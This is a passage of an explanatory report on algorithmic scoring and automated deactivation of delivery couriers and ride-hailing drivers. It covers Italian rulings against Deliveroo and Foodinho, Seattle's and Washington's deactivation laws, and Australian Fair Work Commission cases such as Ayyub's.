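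Deliveroo never gave the court its formula. Suppose reliability is the share of booked sessions a rider attends, and the top group starts at 95%. Danuta, the invented courier, attends all 20 of her sessions and scores 100%. Then she joins a strike and misses two sessions out of 20, so her score falls to 90%. She now books at 3 pm instead of 11 am, and by Prisco's estimate her weekly hours fall from as many as 40 to about 15.

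A rider's score can be slow to recover, because it covered 14 days on which the rider worked rather than two calendar weeks. If Danuta falls into the last group and gets only one shift a week, a missed session will count against her for about 14 weeks.

### Why treating every absence alike was discrimination

Three Bologna unions belonging to the CGIL, a national trade union confederation, sued Deliveroo in December 2019. They argued that the system punished riders for striking and for missing work because of illness or a child's needs.

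The judge did not have to decide whether the riders were employees, because Italian law expressly extends the ban on discrimination to self-employed people who deliver goods through platforms. The law also protects "personal convictions", which Italy's highest court had interpreted as including trade union activity.

Deliveroo applied the same rule to every rider, so the case concerned indirect discrimination, as Manjang's claim against Uber did. The judge reasoned that a rider on strike and a rider who skips work for a trivial reason are in different situations, and that Deliveroo put the striker at a disadvantage by treating them alike.

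Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and refuse every order. But he would have to travel to the delivery zone to log in, and the judge held that turning up for work is incompatible with a strike. Travelling there is equally impractical for somebody who is ill or looking after a sick child. A striker could also cancel his shift well in advance, but Deliveroo could then replace him, and the strike would have no effect.

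The company also argued that booking was optional, since riders could log in without a reservation when a session had room. Prisco said he had never found a session with room. The judge thought that free places were probably scarce, at least in some areas, and that offering another way to get work did not make the booking system lawful.

Deliveroo said its system had no information about why a rider was absent and was not meant to have any. But its witness said staff could use a program to simulate attendance and preserve a rider's scores if an accident stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts or if the site crashed. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons for absence into account and had chosen not to for strikes or illness.

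A platform has good reason to discourage no-shows, which delay meals and take sessions from other riders. The judge objected that riders could not justify an absence on documented, legally relevant grounds, but she did not object to rewarding early cancellation. Deliveroo could have accepted such justifications and kept the scores.

Her reasoning is strongest for strikes. She applied it to illness and childcare too, but the anti-discrimination decree she relied on lists disability and personal beliefs, not ordinary illness or parenthood. The unions produced no figures on the hours strikers had lost, and did not need to, because Italian law requires claimants only to present facts that suggest discrimination. The defendant must then disprove it. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared losing future work.

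### What the unions won

Deliveroo had stopped using the scores for booking on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, and asked the judge to treat the dispute as over. She refused, because the company still denied discriminating and the unions were also seeking damages.

The judge declared the booking conditions discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000 in damages and €7,254 in legal fees. Deliveroo also had to publish the ruling on its website and in its riders' help pages, and pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The riders received no compensation for lost hours.

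*Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an article in a labour law journal, calls this Italy's first court decision on algorithmic discrimination, and probably Europe's. The ruling concerned the booking system, but commentators often name the wrong software. For example, IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* identifies Frank as the discriminatory algorithm, although Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the scores.

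### Glovo's excellence score

Glovo, a Spanish delivery platform, operates in Italy through Foodinho. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check its booking and order-assignment algorithms for discrimination. This was the regulator's first decision about riders, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

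A Milan court annulled the decision in 2022, but the Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. The fine became final when Foodinho failed to take the case back to the lower court.

By then the regulator had inspected the company again. Its second decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), fined Foodinho €5 million, about €137 for each of its 36,545 active riders. The regulator treated the earlier violations as an aggravating factor because Foodinho had made no significant changes since.

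Foodinho released shifts on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 pm and gave priority to riders with a high "excellence score". The score covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform, with recent days counting more. Its four components had different weights in each city. In Florence they were:

| Component | Weight | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 45% | Number of orders delivered |
| Customer rating | 33% | Feedback from customers |
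| High-demand shifts | 17% | Work during the six busiest hours of the week |
| No-shows | 5% | Booked shifts for which the rider did not check in |

Foodinho then stretched each component so that the lowest value in the city became 0 and the highest 5. If customer ratings in Florence range from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.8 gets 4 points and a rider with 4.2 gets 1. With a weight of 33%, the 0.6 gap in their ratings changes the total by about one point, instead of 0.2. Small differences in customers' opinions can therefore separate riders who do nearly the same work. In 2024 Foodinho said it intended to drop this step.

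Foodinho maintained that riders chose their shifts freely. Its own data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders who booked later could not get them. The regulator concluded that the score significantly affected riders' work and that the company calculated it solely by automated means.

Foodinho cited an expert report on human intervention, but the report found only 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. These changes corrected scores or altered shifts, and did not show that people had originally assigned the scores.

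Riders also had little chance of disputing their customer ratings. They could see positive and negative feedback but not which order it concerned, so they could only make a general complaint. Foodinho gave the regulator no information about how it handled these complaints or how they ended.

This finding differs from the one against Uber in the Netherlands. The Italian regulator found that Foodinho had breached Article 22 by not providing the safeguards that the contract exception requires. It did not dispute that the exception could cover the company's automated decisions.

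In November 2023 a Palermo court held that three of the score's four components, all except customer rating, were discriminatory, and ordered Foodinho to adopt a plan to remove the effects. Those three components together made up 67% of the score in Florence. The regulator was also concerned about customer ratings, since customers' prejudices can affect them.

### Automatic blocks and face checks

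In 2022, Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and imposed 53,861 temporary blocks, considerably more than it had active riders. Software imposed a block when, for instance, a rider held too much cash from customers or a document expired. Staff then checked whatever the rider submitted to get the block lifted.

Foodinho had a fuller formal procedure for deactivating riders. It suspended the rider, emailed the accusation and allowed six days for a reply, which its operations team considered. But Garante Privacy found no evidence that staff had any real influence over some categories of cases, such as accounts flagged for booking shifts faster than a human could.

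The company's expert report was weak evidence here too. It covered only records containing an operator's email address in a particular format, so it could not have found deactivations the system had made alone. It also cited staff's modest workload as evidence that people had made the decisions, but the inspectors counted almost 40% more deactivations per day than the report did.

Foodinho said it did not remove riders in Italy for a "bad rating" or "many reassignments", but the regulator found cases in which operators had recorded those reasons. A reassignment occurs when a rider refuses an order or gives it up after accepting it. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding riders or reducing their work because they decline jobs.

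Riders could also lose access to shifts, while keeping their accounts, because of face checks. If a rider failed a check or did not take it, Foodinho locked their booking calendar until they passed. In July 2022 it suspended the checks because a bug was closing the app during the selfie and recording the attempt as failed, which could block riders through no fault of their own. These failures don't measure how well the software recognises faces. Foodinho resumed testing in February 2023, and by September the checks were again in use throughout Italy.

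The regulator banned the face checks. It held that no Italian law authorised the use of biometric data to stop riders from sharing accounts, and that a rider could pass the check and then hand his phone to someone else. The checks had also been suspended for more than six months, which showed that the service could run without them.

### The message to Sebastian Galassi

The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider in Florence, died following a road accident while delivering for Glovo on 1 October 2022. Two days later his account received a message saying that Foodinho had deactivated it for "failure to comply with the Terms and Conditions".

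An employee had deactivated the account by hand to stop others from using it. The system's list of reasons did not include death, so the employee chose "other". The software then sent the standard message, as it did whenever an account's status changed.

Foodinho blamed human error. The regulator rejected this because the system had worked as the company had configured it, and a manager had told the employee to proceed "as for the others".

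The message was unrelated to the actual reason for the decision. This was also a problem for living riders, because the same text went out after every block and deactivation. It suggested that the decision was final and did not mention that a rider could answer the accusation or supply a missing document. Riders who believed it might have given up appeals they could have won.

### What Foodinho had to change

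The regulator set deadlines for the main changes:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Delete riders' biometric data | 30 days |
| Rewrite the messages about blocks and deactivations | 60 days |
| Provide human intervention and a way to contest automated decisions | 60 days |
| Check the accuracy of the algorithms' results | Start within 60 days, finish within another 90 |
| Prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback | Start within 60 days, finish within another 90 |

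Foodinho also had to train its reviewers and let them disregard the algorithm's output. These requirements are meant to counter automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Outside researchers can help with such investigations. According to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, the regulator confirmed that Glovo's app shared riders' movements with undisclosed third parties. Technical researchers had presented this finding, based on analysis of the app's network traffic, at a hackers' congress in 2023. The article suggests that regulators in other countries could use the Italian findings to examine the app there.

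### One rider's appeal and a union's lawsuit

An appeal by Prisco could at most have restored the five points he lost for cancelling late, and the next rider to cancel late would have lost points under the same rule. Deliveroo reserved the first booking time for a fixed 15% of riders, so an appeal that moved one rider into that group would have pushed another out.

The unions could challenge the rule itself without naming a rider it had harmed, because Italian law lets representative organisations sue when discrimination affects a group whose members cannot be readily identified. This meant no rider had to risk losing shifts by becoming the claimant. In Manjang's case, by contrast, one courier had to show that Uber's rule had harmed both him and his group.

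But a ruling against a design may do little for the people the design has already harmed. Like Uber's suspended drivers, a Deliveroo rider would still have had to prove his own loss. The ruling also doesn't guarantee that the replacement will be better, as Foodinho's second fine shows. Workers need individual appeals to correct their own records, as well as collective challenges to change the rule that produced them.

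### When the offers slowly stop

Deliveroo at least told riders every Sunday when they could book shifts, so a rider who moved down a group knew that something had changed. Freelancers on Taskrabbit and Upwork, where clients look for help with household jobs or professional projects, may receive no such signal. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes workers who stay on such platforms for months while invitations from clients dwindle.

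Upwork says its Job Success Score affects a freelancer's place in search results. Taskrabbit says visibility depends on availability, location, price and "business factors". A worker may also get fewer invitations because clients want something else, demand has dropped or she has changed her profile. She sees only an empty calendar, and there is no single decision she can appeal.

Wang proposes records that link changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. Suppose a translator's invitations fall from 20 a month to 10, while the number of translation jobs on the platform falls by 30%. Lower demand would explain a fall to about 14. A reviewer could ask whether a wrongly recorded rating, a higher price or a change in the algorithm explains the other four lost invitations. The translator cannot tell whether she has anything to contest without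 the platform's figures.

A union could compare the records of many freelancers. If invitations fell for all translators, the cause is probably lower demand. If they fell mainly for those who had recently received one bad review, the union would have reason to examine the ranking. It would still need to know whether clients had seen these translators and chosen somebody else, or whether the platform had stopped showing them.

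## Seattle and Washington State: a legal right to challenge deactivation

Seattle and Washington State regulate deactivation directly, requiring platforms to have an acceptable reason, show their evidence and respond when a worker challenges the decision. In Europe, couriers and drivers have contested lockouts mainly under data protection and discrimination law, which cover the loss of an account only in part. The United States has no federal law on deactivation, as Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues note in *FareShare* (2025), so most American workers can appeal only to the platform that removed them.

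### Appeals without a legal right

Ride-hailing platforms in Chicago deactivated more than 30,000 drivers between January 2019 and July 2026, and about 3.5% of them had returned, according to city data cited in the Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). The figure does not show how many appealed or how many deserved to return.

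One driver in the article, Gregory Hardin, said Uber deactivated him two weeks after he bought a new iPhone, because the company had flagged a login from another device. (A change of device was also one of the signals Uber's software checked for in Manjang's case.) Hardin wrote a detailed appeal and emailed repeatedly, without success. Uber said that people review every appeal.

Other drivers had more success with the help of a television station. In ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026), Moises Butron said Uber had treated his new driving licence as a forgery. Unlike the old one, it left out his middle initial. Valorie Maloney lost her account for "fraud" and said she had only updated her licence to her married name. Uber reinstated both after the station sent it their documents. It also reinstated most of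 the other drivers whose cases the station passed on.

Uber said that its detection systems may have flagged these drivers but that a human reviewer made the errors. If so, the drivers had already had the human review that European law offers, and the reviewer had failed to recognise a changed surname. Because the station chose which cases to pursue, the cases show that such mistakes can remain after Uber's review, but not how often they do.

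Figures on how often workers successfully contest deactivation conflict. In the Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, nearly half of the workers who had lost access later cleared their names. In New York, an advocacy group surveyed 341 drivers and found that 95% of the 154 who had appealed against deactivation by Uber had lost, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process for the city's drivers, dismissed the survey and said it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 and said they might include drivers it had deactivated more than a year earlier, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

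Both New York figures could be accurate. A survey of deactivated drivers tends to miss those who are already back at work, and an organisation that opens cases can decline hopeless ones.

### What Seattle requires of delivery platforms

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers couriers and many other app workers but not ride-hailing drivers, who have a separate state system. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' online complaint form, *Deactivation Compliant*, a worker qualifies if they did at least 25% of their work in Seattle in the past 180 days or if the incident behind the deactivation happened there. The ordinance's definition of deactivation includes temporary blocks, so it also covers suspensions.

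The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on the ordinance, reproduces its main requirements. A platform must give workers a written policy that is specific enough for them to know how to avoid breaking it. Its rules must be reasonably related to "safe and efficient operations". Under the ordinance's list of examples, a platform may not deactivate people because of:

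- when or how much they work, which offers they refuse, or orders they cancel with good cause
- an average of customer ratings alone
- a background check or driving record, except for egregious misconduct or where another law requires it
- contacting the platform, speaking about pay and conditions, or asserting their legal rights

The word "alone" gives platforms some discretion. The court noted that a platform may still act on ratings if it also considers, for example, the comments that came with them. Danuta, the invented courier, could not lose her account just because her average had fallen to 4.68. Her platform would also have to consider other information, and might find from the comments that her latest one-star rating was about cold food.

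Before most deactivations, the platform must also investigate fairly and objectively, and show that the violation more likely than not took place. It must apply its rules consistently and consider mitigating circumstances, such as the worker's record. The platform therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas Danuta had to prove her innocence without seeing the accusation.

The ordinance's section on investigations does not expressly require a person to conduct them. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action against DoorDash assume that the ordinance does require this. They accuse the company of deactivating Seattle couriers because of faulty location and speed data, without a human investigation, according to ClassActionU's *Seattle DoorDash Drivers Fight Back Against Sudden and Unfair App Deactivations*. These are one side's allegations, but the case could settle how much of an investigation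 a platform may leave to software.

A platform may deactivate a worker before investigating if somebody alleges egregious misconduct, which includes endangering people, threatening them or intentionally causing economic harm. It must then normally finish investigating within 14 days. Danuta's platform could have blocked her as soon as the customer said she had threatened him. The exception may be broad, since a platform could describe almost any suspected fraud as intentional economic harm.

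The worker is entitled to notice, the records supporting the decision and an internal appeal. She can also sue the platform over any breach of the ordinance.

The city is gaining its enforcement powers in stages. Until 31 May 2027, it can check whether a platform followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Provides New Worker Protections* (2025). Until then, if a platform deactivates a courier over ratings alone, the city can make it carry out a missing investigation, but the courier has to go to court to challenge the reason itself.

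By March 2026, 249 workers had asked the city about the law. Staff had helped more than 30 of them return to work and had made companies repeat the process in more than 20 cases, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*. These numbers are low for 14 months, perhaps because platforms mostly comply or because few couriers know their rights. Nobody can tell which without a count of all deactivations in Seattle.

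### Uber and Instacart's free-speech case

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart challenged the ordinance in federal court shortly before it took effect. They objected to having to give workers a written policy and to the rule that the policy must relate to safety and efficiency, but they did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivation itself. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and the companies argued that Seattle was forcing them to publish a document and dictating its content.

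They also argued that the ordinance was unconstitutionally vague. They said "reasonably related" gave them too little guidance and the list of forbidden policies was contradictory, since a customer rating, for instance, might well be related to efficiency.

The companies asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the city from enforcing the law against them while the case continued. A district judge refused, and on 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one.

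The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct, namely closing accounts, and affects speech only incidentally. It compared the ordinance to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates whom an employer hires even though it also requires him to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only."

The majority added that the companies would probably lose even if the ordinance did regulate speech. A government may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial public interest and is not too burdensome. A single web page would satisfy Seattle's requirement, and the companies could say there that they disagree with the city.

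All three judges rejected the vagueness argument. The law uses the word "reasonable" everywhere, and the examples make its meaning more precise. The majority also saw a practical reason to trust delivery ratings less than ride ratings, because passengers watch the driver work, unlike customers waiting at home for a meal.

Judge Mark Bennett dissented on free speech and would have sent the case back for the district court to apply a free-speech test. He considered writing and publishing a policy to be speech. He thought the required content was a matter of opinion because safety and efficiency often conflict, and a company deciding which rules serve them has to take a position on how to balance them. He also pointed out that until June 2027 the city can fine companies over their written policies but not for unwarranted deactivations, which suggests the speech requirement is more than a side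 effect. The majority answered that workers can already sue over the deactivations themselves. That weakens Bennett's point about timing but does not settle whether a deactivation policy is fact or opinion.

The court decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, so the ruling is not a final judgment on the ordinance. The companies asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and Seattle opposed the request in June, as Morse (2026) reported in *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have published a decision on the request.

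Uber says the law keeps problematic couriers on the platform longer and has harmed thousands of orders, according to Legal Newsline. Some such harm is likely, because couriers usually keep working during an investigation. To weigh it, the city would need to know what share of all orders those thousands represent, and how many couriers kept their work because an investigation cleared them.

### A union to represent the drivers

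Ride-hailing drivers in Seattle gained a right to challenge deactivation earlier, in July 2021, under a separate city ordinance. A 2022 state law, which Uber, Lyft and the drivers' union supported, gave drivers across Washington a similar right. It has applied to deactivations since January 2023.

Washington State gives drivers a right to challenge deactivation and also pays for their representation. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, Drivers Union runs a centre that represents drivers in appeals. Drivers can use it after losing access to a platform for at least three days in a row, and the platform must tell deactivated drivers how to contact it.

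The union first tries to settle the case with the platform. If that fails, it can take the dispute to a panel that includes a neutral member chosen by both sides. The panel applies a "just cause" standard, which in the United States usually protects only employees with a union contract. Its decisions are binding and can include back pay. Drivers can use this external appeal without their own lawyer or a ruling that they are employees.

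But Uber's 2023 agreement with the centre does not cover many of the most serious accusations. Drivers cannot appeal if Uber deactivated them for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination or driving under the influence, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. The drivers in Amsterdam and the licence holders in Chicago all faced accusations of fraud or falsified documents. Under this agreement, whether a driver can contest a deactivation seems to depend on the reason Uber gives for it.

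### What an 80% success rate can show

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues write that platforms in Washington overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal. The number comes from *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a 2023 University of Washington report by Schwartz, Weber and Brown on Seattle's earlier system. They analysed about 1,400 cases from 1 July 2021 to 31 January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16.

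*UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers who received help from the union got their accounts back, a narrower finding than the later summary suggests. The figure excludes drivers who appealed to Uber or Lyft on their own and those who gave up. Lyft similarly objected that the study ignored the other ways to request a review.

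A reinstatement also does not always mean that the platform was wrong. More than half of the cases concerned what the researchers called minor issues. Some were real errors, such as a false finding in a background check. Others involved expired licences, and a driver who renews her licence can be reinstated even if the platform was right to deactivate her.

Suppose that every appeal is decided correctly and that one in five deactivated drivers appeals. The one-in-five figure is invented, since no published figure seems to exist. Of 100 deactivated drivers, 20 would then appeal and 16 would win. The other 80 cases would never be examined, so the share of deactivations that were wrongful could be anywhere from 16%, if the platform was right about all 80, to 96%, if it was wrong about all of them.

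The range depends heavily on how many people appeal:

| Share who appeal, with 80% of appeals successful | Lowest possible share of wrongful deactivations | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 99% |
| 20% | 16% | 96% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

If half of the 16 winners had merely renewed a document, the range for one in five would shift to between 8% and 88%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which suggests a lower error rate among those who don't. But language also keeps people from appealing. Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023) found that 83% of the drivers surveyed did not speak English as their first language. Some of them may have had strong cases that they never managed to present.

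By the same arithmetic, Chicago's 3.5% and Seattle's 80% could describe equally error-prone platforms. If only about 4.4% of deactivated Chicago drivers appealed and 80% of them won, 3.5% of all deactivated drivers there would get their accounts back. The figures differ so much partly because Chicago's counts everyone who lost an account, while Seattle's counts only those with a representative.

Schwartz and colleagues also found that platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour more often got their accounts back. They concluded that platforms had more often removed drivers of colour over problems that could be resolved. This is a reasonable inference if similar cases from both groups reached the union. But the union offers help in many languages, and it may have been especially good at attracting or helping immigrant drivers with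 strong cases. The difference is a good reason to investigate bias, but it doesn't show whether the software, the reviewers or the customers' complaints caused it.

Successful challenges took a long time, with a median suspension of 111 days among drivers who returned. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, told Yoon-Hendricks that a drunk passenger attacked him in September 2022 after he stopped to let her vomit. The police dropped the matter soon afterwards, but Uber had deactivated him and did not reply to him. With the union's help, he got an answer in March 2023 and got his account back in August. He kept driving for Lyft in the meantime, but found only enough business there for part-time work.

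### Working out the lost pay

The rules in Washington let a wrongly deactivated driver recover lost earnings, based on the driver's daily average over the 12 weeks before the deactivation. A driver who earned $10,080 in those 84 days averaged $120 a day and would be owed $13,320, plus 12% interest, for 111 days without access. If the platform neither supplies the earnings records nor accepts the driver's, Seattle's rules set a flat $200 a day.

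Until recently, Drivers Union did this by hand. A field representative interviewed the driver, often in the driver's own language, and photographed 12 weeks of earnings statements on the driver's phone. The legal team typed the figures into a spreadsheet and calculated the interest separately. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back. Some drivers had lost all access to the app and could not open their statements.

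Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare to replace the photographs and typing. The driver logs in to Uber or Lyft through an outside data service, which copies the trip history. A lawyer then enters the date of deactivation, and the tool produces a report for use in negotiations or arbitration.

The union tried it for three months from 31 December 2024. The trial's 178 sign-ups were linked accounts, not drivers, since many of the 122 registered users connected both Uber and Lyft. The results were:

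| Task | Before | With FareShare |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting a driver's earnings | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Producing the lost-pay report | 2 to 3 hours | About 2 minutes, after 2 to 24 hours for the data to arrive |

The time savings are based on staff estimates and a one-day visit, during which the researchers watched seven field representatives and two lawyers. Data never arrived for 35 of the 178 accounts, mostly because of faults at the outside service that the union could not fix. Representatives kept taking screenshots as a backup. Uber's warnings of a login from Chicago frightened some drivers, understandably, since logins from unexpected places can themselves get a driver deactivated.

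The trip records were useful for more than calculating pay. In one dispute, a company had left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the lawyers used the coordinates in FareShare's data to confirm it. The researchers established that the tool saves the union work, but they did not measure whether drivers won more often, returned sooner or received more money.

Many drivers seem to recover much less than they lost. By the time of the study, the union had helped more than 1,400 drivers return and had won about $3.5 million, or some $2,500 per returning driver. At the flat rate, that is less than 13 days' pay, while the median suspension lasted 111 days. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods, some drivers earned money on another app in the meantime, and those who only had to renew a document may have been owed nothing. But most cases end in a settlement,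 and a driver who urgently needs to work again has good reason to accept a deal that restores her account with little or no back pay.

### Laws elsewhere in the United States

Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that prepares for a new appeals process and lets drivers form a union, which could represent them. Colorado's 2024 law requires ride-hailing platforms to disclose how they deactivate drivers and how drivers can appeal, and to report deactivations periodically. It also provides for an organisation to represent drivers. The periodic reports could supply the total missing from Washington's 80% figure.

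Legislators in Maryland, Virginia and Ohio have proposed or passed rules on contesting deactivations, according to the Economic Hardship Reporting Project. New York City went further and banned Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. A district court has blocked that law, and unions and workers' advocates have asked a federal appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

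## Australia: an outside tribunal reviews deactivations

In Australia, a driver or courier who loses an account can take the platform to the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that also hears employees' unfair dismissal claims. The Commission can order the platform to reopen the account and restore lost pay. Its published decisions quote Uber's messages and phone calls to drivers at length, so they show how a platform's internal review works in practice.

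### Who can bring a claim

A 2024 law extended protection to "employee-like" workers, who are contractors in law but have little control over their terms. The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) sets out the definition. The worker must personally do all or most of the work and meet at least two of three tests: low bargaining power, pay no higher than a comparable employee's, and little authority over how the work is done. A courier doesn't have to prove that she is an employee to qualify for this protection.

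To qualify, a courier must have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. She must also earn less than an income limit, then A$183,100, according to HR Legal (2025), an Australian law firm. An average of 60 paid hours a month or three days a week counts as regular work. Waiting time is not included in the paid hours, so a courier who is online for 25 hours a week but delivering for only 13 has about 56 paid hours a month. She could still qualify by working three days a week.

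Some claims fail at this stage. HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim* describes a courier who did not meet the six-month requirement. But a driver who took almost nine weeks off was still protected, according to HCAMag's *Uber loses battle over driver's nine-week overseas break*. Workers must also apply within 21 days, unless the Commission finds exceptional circumstances.

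### The Deactivation Code

The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), or the Code, sets out what a platform normally has to do:

1. Warn the worker in writing, with the reason, and allow a reasonable time to put things right.
2. If the problem continues or another arises, send a preliminary deactivation notice that gives the reason and explains the right to respond and to ask for a discussion.
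3. Have a "human representative" consider the response, and make any further inquiries that are reasonably warranted.
4. End the worker's access only for a valid reason that the platform considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established.
5. Tell the worker the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

The platform can skip the warning in cases such as fraud or danger, and a single complaint may be enough to justify this. It can also suspend the worker before sending the preliminary notice. The Code sets no fixed deadlines, so a suspended worker and the platform may disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" time. A union delegate may represent the worker at this stage, but a lawyer acting professionally may not.

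If the platform complied with the Code, the Commission cannot find the deactivation unfair. Otherwise, the Commission considers whether there was a valid reason, which steps the platform followed and anything else it thinks relevant. The Code does not apply to serious misconduct, and a deactivation that occurs because of it is not unfair.

The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026* amended the Code in June 2026. The drivers in the leading cases all lost their accounts in 2025, while the original text was in force.

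### Umair Ayyub and the 85% rating

Umair Ayyub had completed more than 18,000 passenger trips for Uber before he switched to food delivery in Canberra. He then made 5,856 deliveries without a recorded complaint about a defective order. On 8 July 2025 Uber Eats deactivated him because his satisfaction rating was below 85%. A deputy president of the Fair Work Commission rejected his claim in January 2026, but a three-member Full Bench overturned her ruling on 10 April. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the decision in detail.

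Customers and restaurants rated deliveries with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. In the last 100 rated trips before his preliminary notice, Ayyub had 20 negative ratings, nine of them without an explanation. One restaurant complained that he had no delivery bag. He testified that he always used one, and Uber did not challenge this.

His union, the Transport Workers' Union (TWU), says he had only nine thumbs-down in more than 700 deliveries (TWU, 2026). This is compatible with Uber's count. At a rating rate of 7.2%, 100 rated trips correspond to about 1,400 deliveries, so 20 negative ratings would be 1.4% of all deliveries, close to the union's 1.3%. Uber left out customers who did not rate him, while the union in effect counted them all as satisfied. Most of them probably had nothing to complain about, but neither side could know.

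Uber introduced the 85% threshold in late 2024 but did not tell Ayyub about it until 21 February 2025. It never told couriers how it applied the threshold. One part of the test was a running rating that began with an "educational" notification. The other required 85% over the last ten rated trips.

After his final warning, Ayyub's rating for new deliveries was 85.7%. He still failed because the running rating included the earlier results. Invented figures for Danuta, the courier from earlier examples, show how this happens:

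| Period | Thumbs-up | Rated deliveries | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the notification to the final warning | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| After the final warning | 12 | 14 | 85.7% |
| Running total | 26 | 34 | 76.5% |

Danuta has done what the warning asked, but her running total is still more than eight points below the required 85%. She would need 20 more thumbs-up in a row to reach it. If she continued at 85.7%, she would reach it only after 420 ratings since the warning. With 7.2% of deliveries rated, that would take about 5,800 deliveries, nearly as many as Ayyub made in his whole time at Uber Eats.

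The ten-trip test has the opposite weakness of relying on too few ratings. Eight thumbs-up out of ten is only 80%, so a courier needs at least nine. A courier who pleases 90% of the people who rate her would still fail about 26% of the time by chance.

The Full Bench found the threshold unreasonable as Uber had applied it, partly because Uber had judged couriers on ratings from before it told them about the standard. A platform may still be able to set a minimum rating if it announces the number and the method beforehand. Two earlier Commission decisions had found an 85% threshold reasonable, but the workers in those cases represented themselves, while Ayyub had the union and a barrister, who raised points the Commission had not considered before.

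### Why the bench required a person's judgment

Software handled Ayyub's case up to and including the preliminary notice. The bench found that "no human is involved in any decision-making" at those stages. A review team in the Philippines or India then read his response, but could consider only five prescribed matters. The reviewers had to disregard what Ayyub had written about parking, traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings in Canberra, because none of it was among the five.

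A human therefore took part before Uber closed the account. The Amsterdam appeal court asked whether such a review was more than symbolic, and a reviewer who must ignore the worker's explanation would struggle to meet that test. The Australian bench reached a similar result by holding that the Code's wording implied "a weighing of relevant considerations", which only a person could do.

The Code expressly mentions a human only when it describes how the platform considers the worker's response. But even before sending the preliminary notice, the platform must consider "on reasonable grounds" that deactivation is justified. If a notice goes out automatically whenever a number falls below 85, nobody has considered whether deactivating that particular worker is justified. The people who chose the threshold may have weighed what justifies deactivation in general, but they could not have considered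 Ayyub's circumstances at that point.

The bench found two further breaches. Uber told Ayyub in its warnings that he could seek support from "a person", but did not say that this could be a union delegate or employee. Uber also decided on 3 June to deactivate him but did not tell him until 8 July. The bench contrasted this five-week delay with the speed of the automated steps before it.

The Commission ordered Uber to reactivate Ayyub and told the parties to work out his lost pay. The TWU says such rulings have led Uber to use more "human led processes" and deactivate fewer people, but it gives no figures.

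### Complaints without enough detail to answer

A customer's accusation of misconduct against a driver is harder for a tribunal to check than a numerical rating, because there may be no witness or record and the platform may withhold most of the accusation.

Zeeshan Khan delivered for Uber Eats from November 2022. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), a customer complained in August 2024 that Khan had offered money for a kiss and would not leave. Uber blocked his account for two days and then warned him. In July 2025 a woman reported that her courier had asked at 1 am whether she was alone and had wanted her Snapchat contact. Two days later, before anyone had spoken to Khan, Uber wrote to her that "this behaviour will not be tolerated" and gave her a refund.

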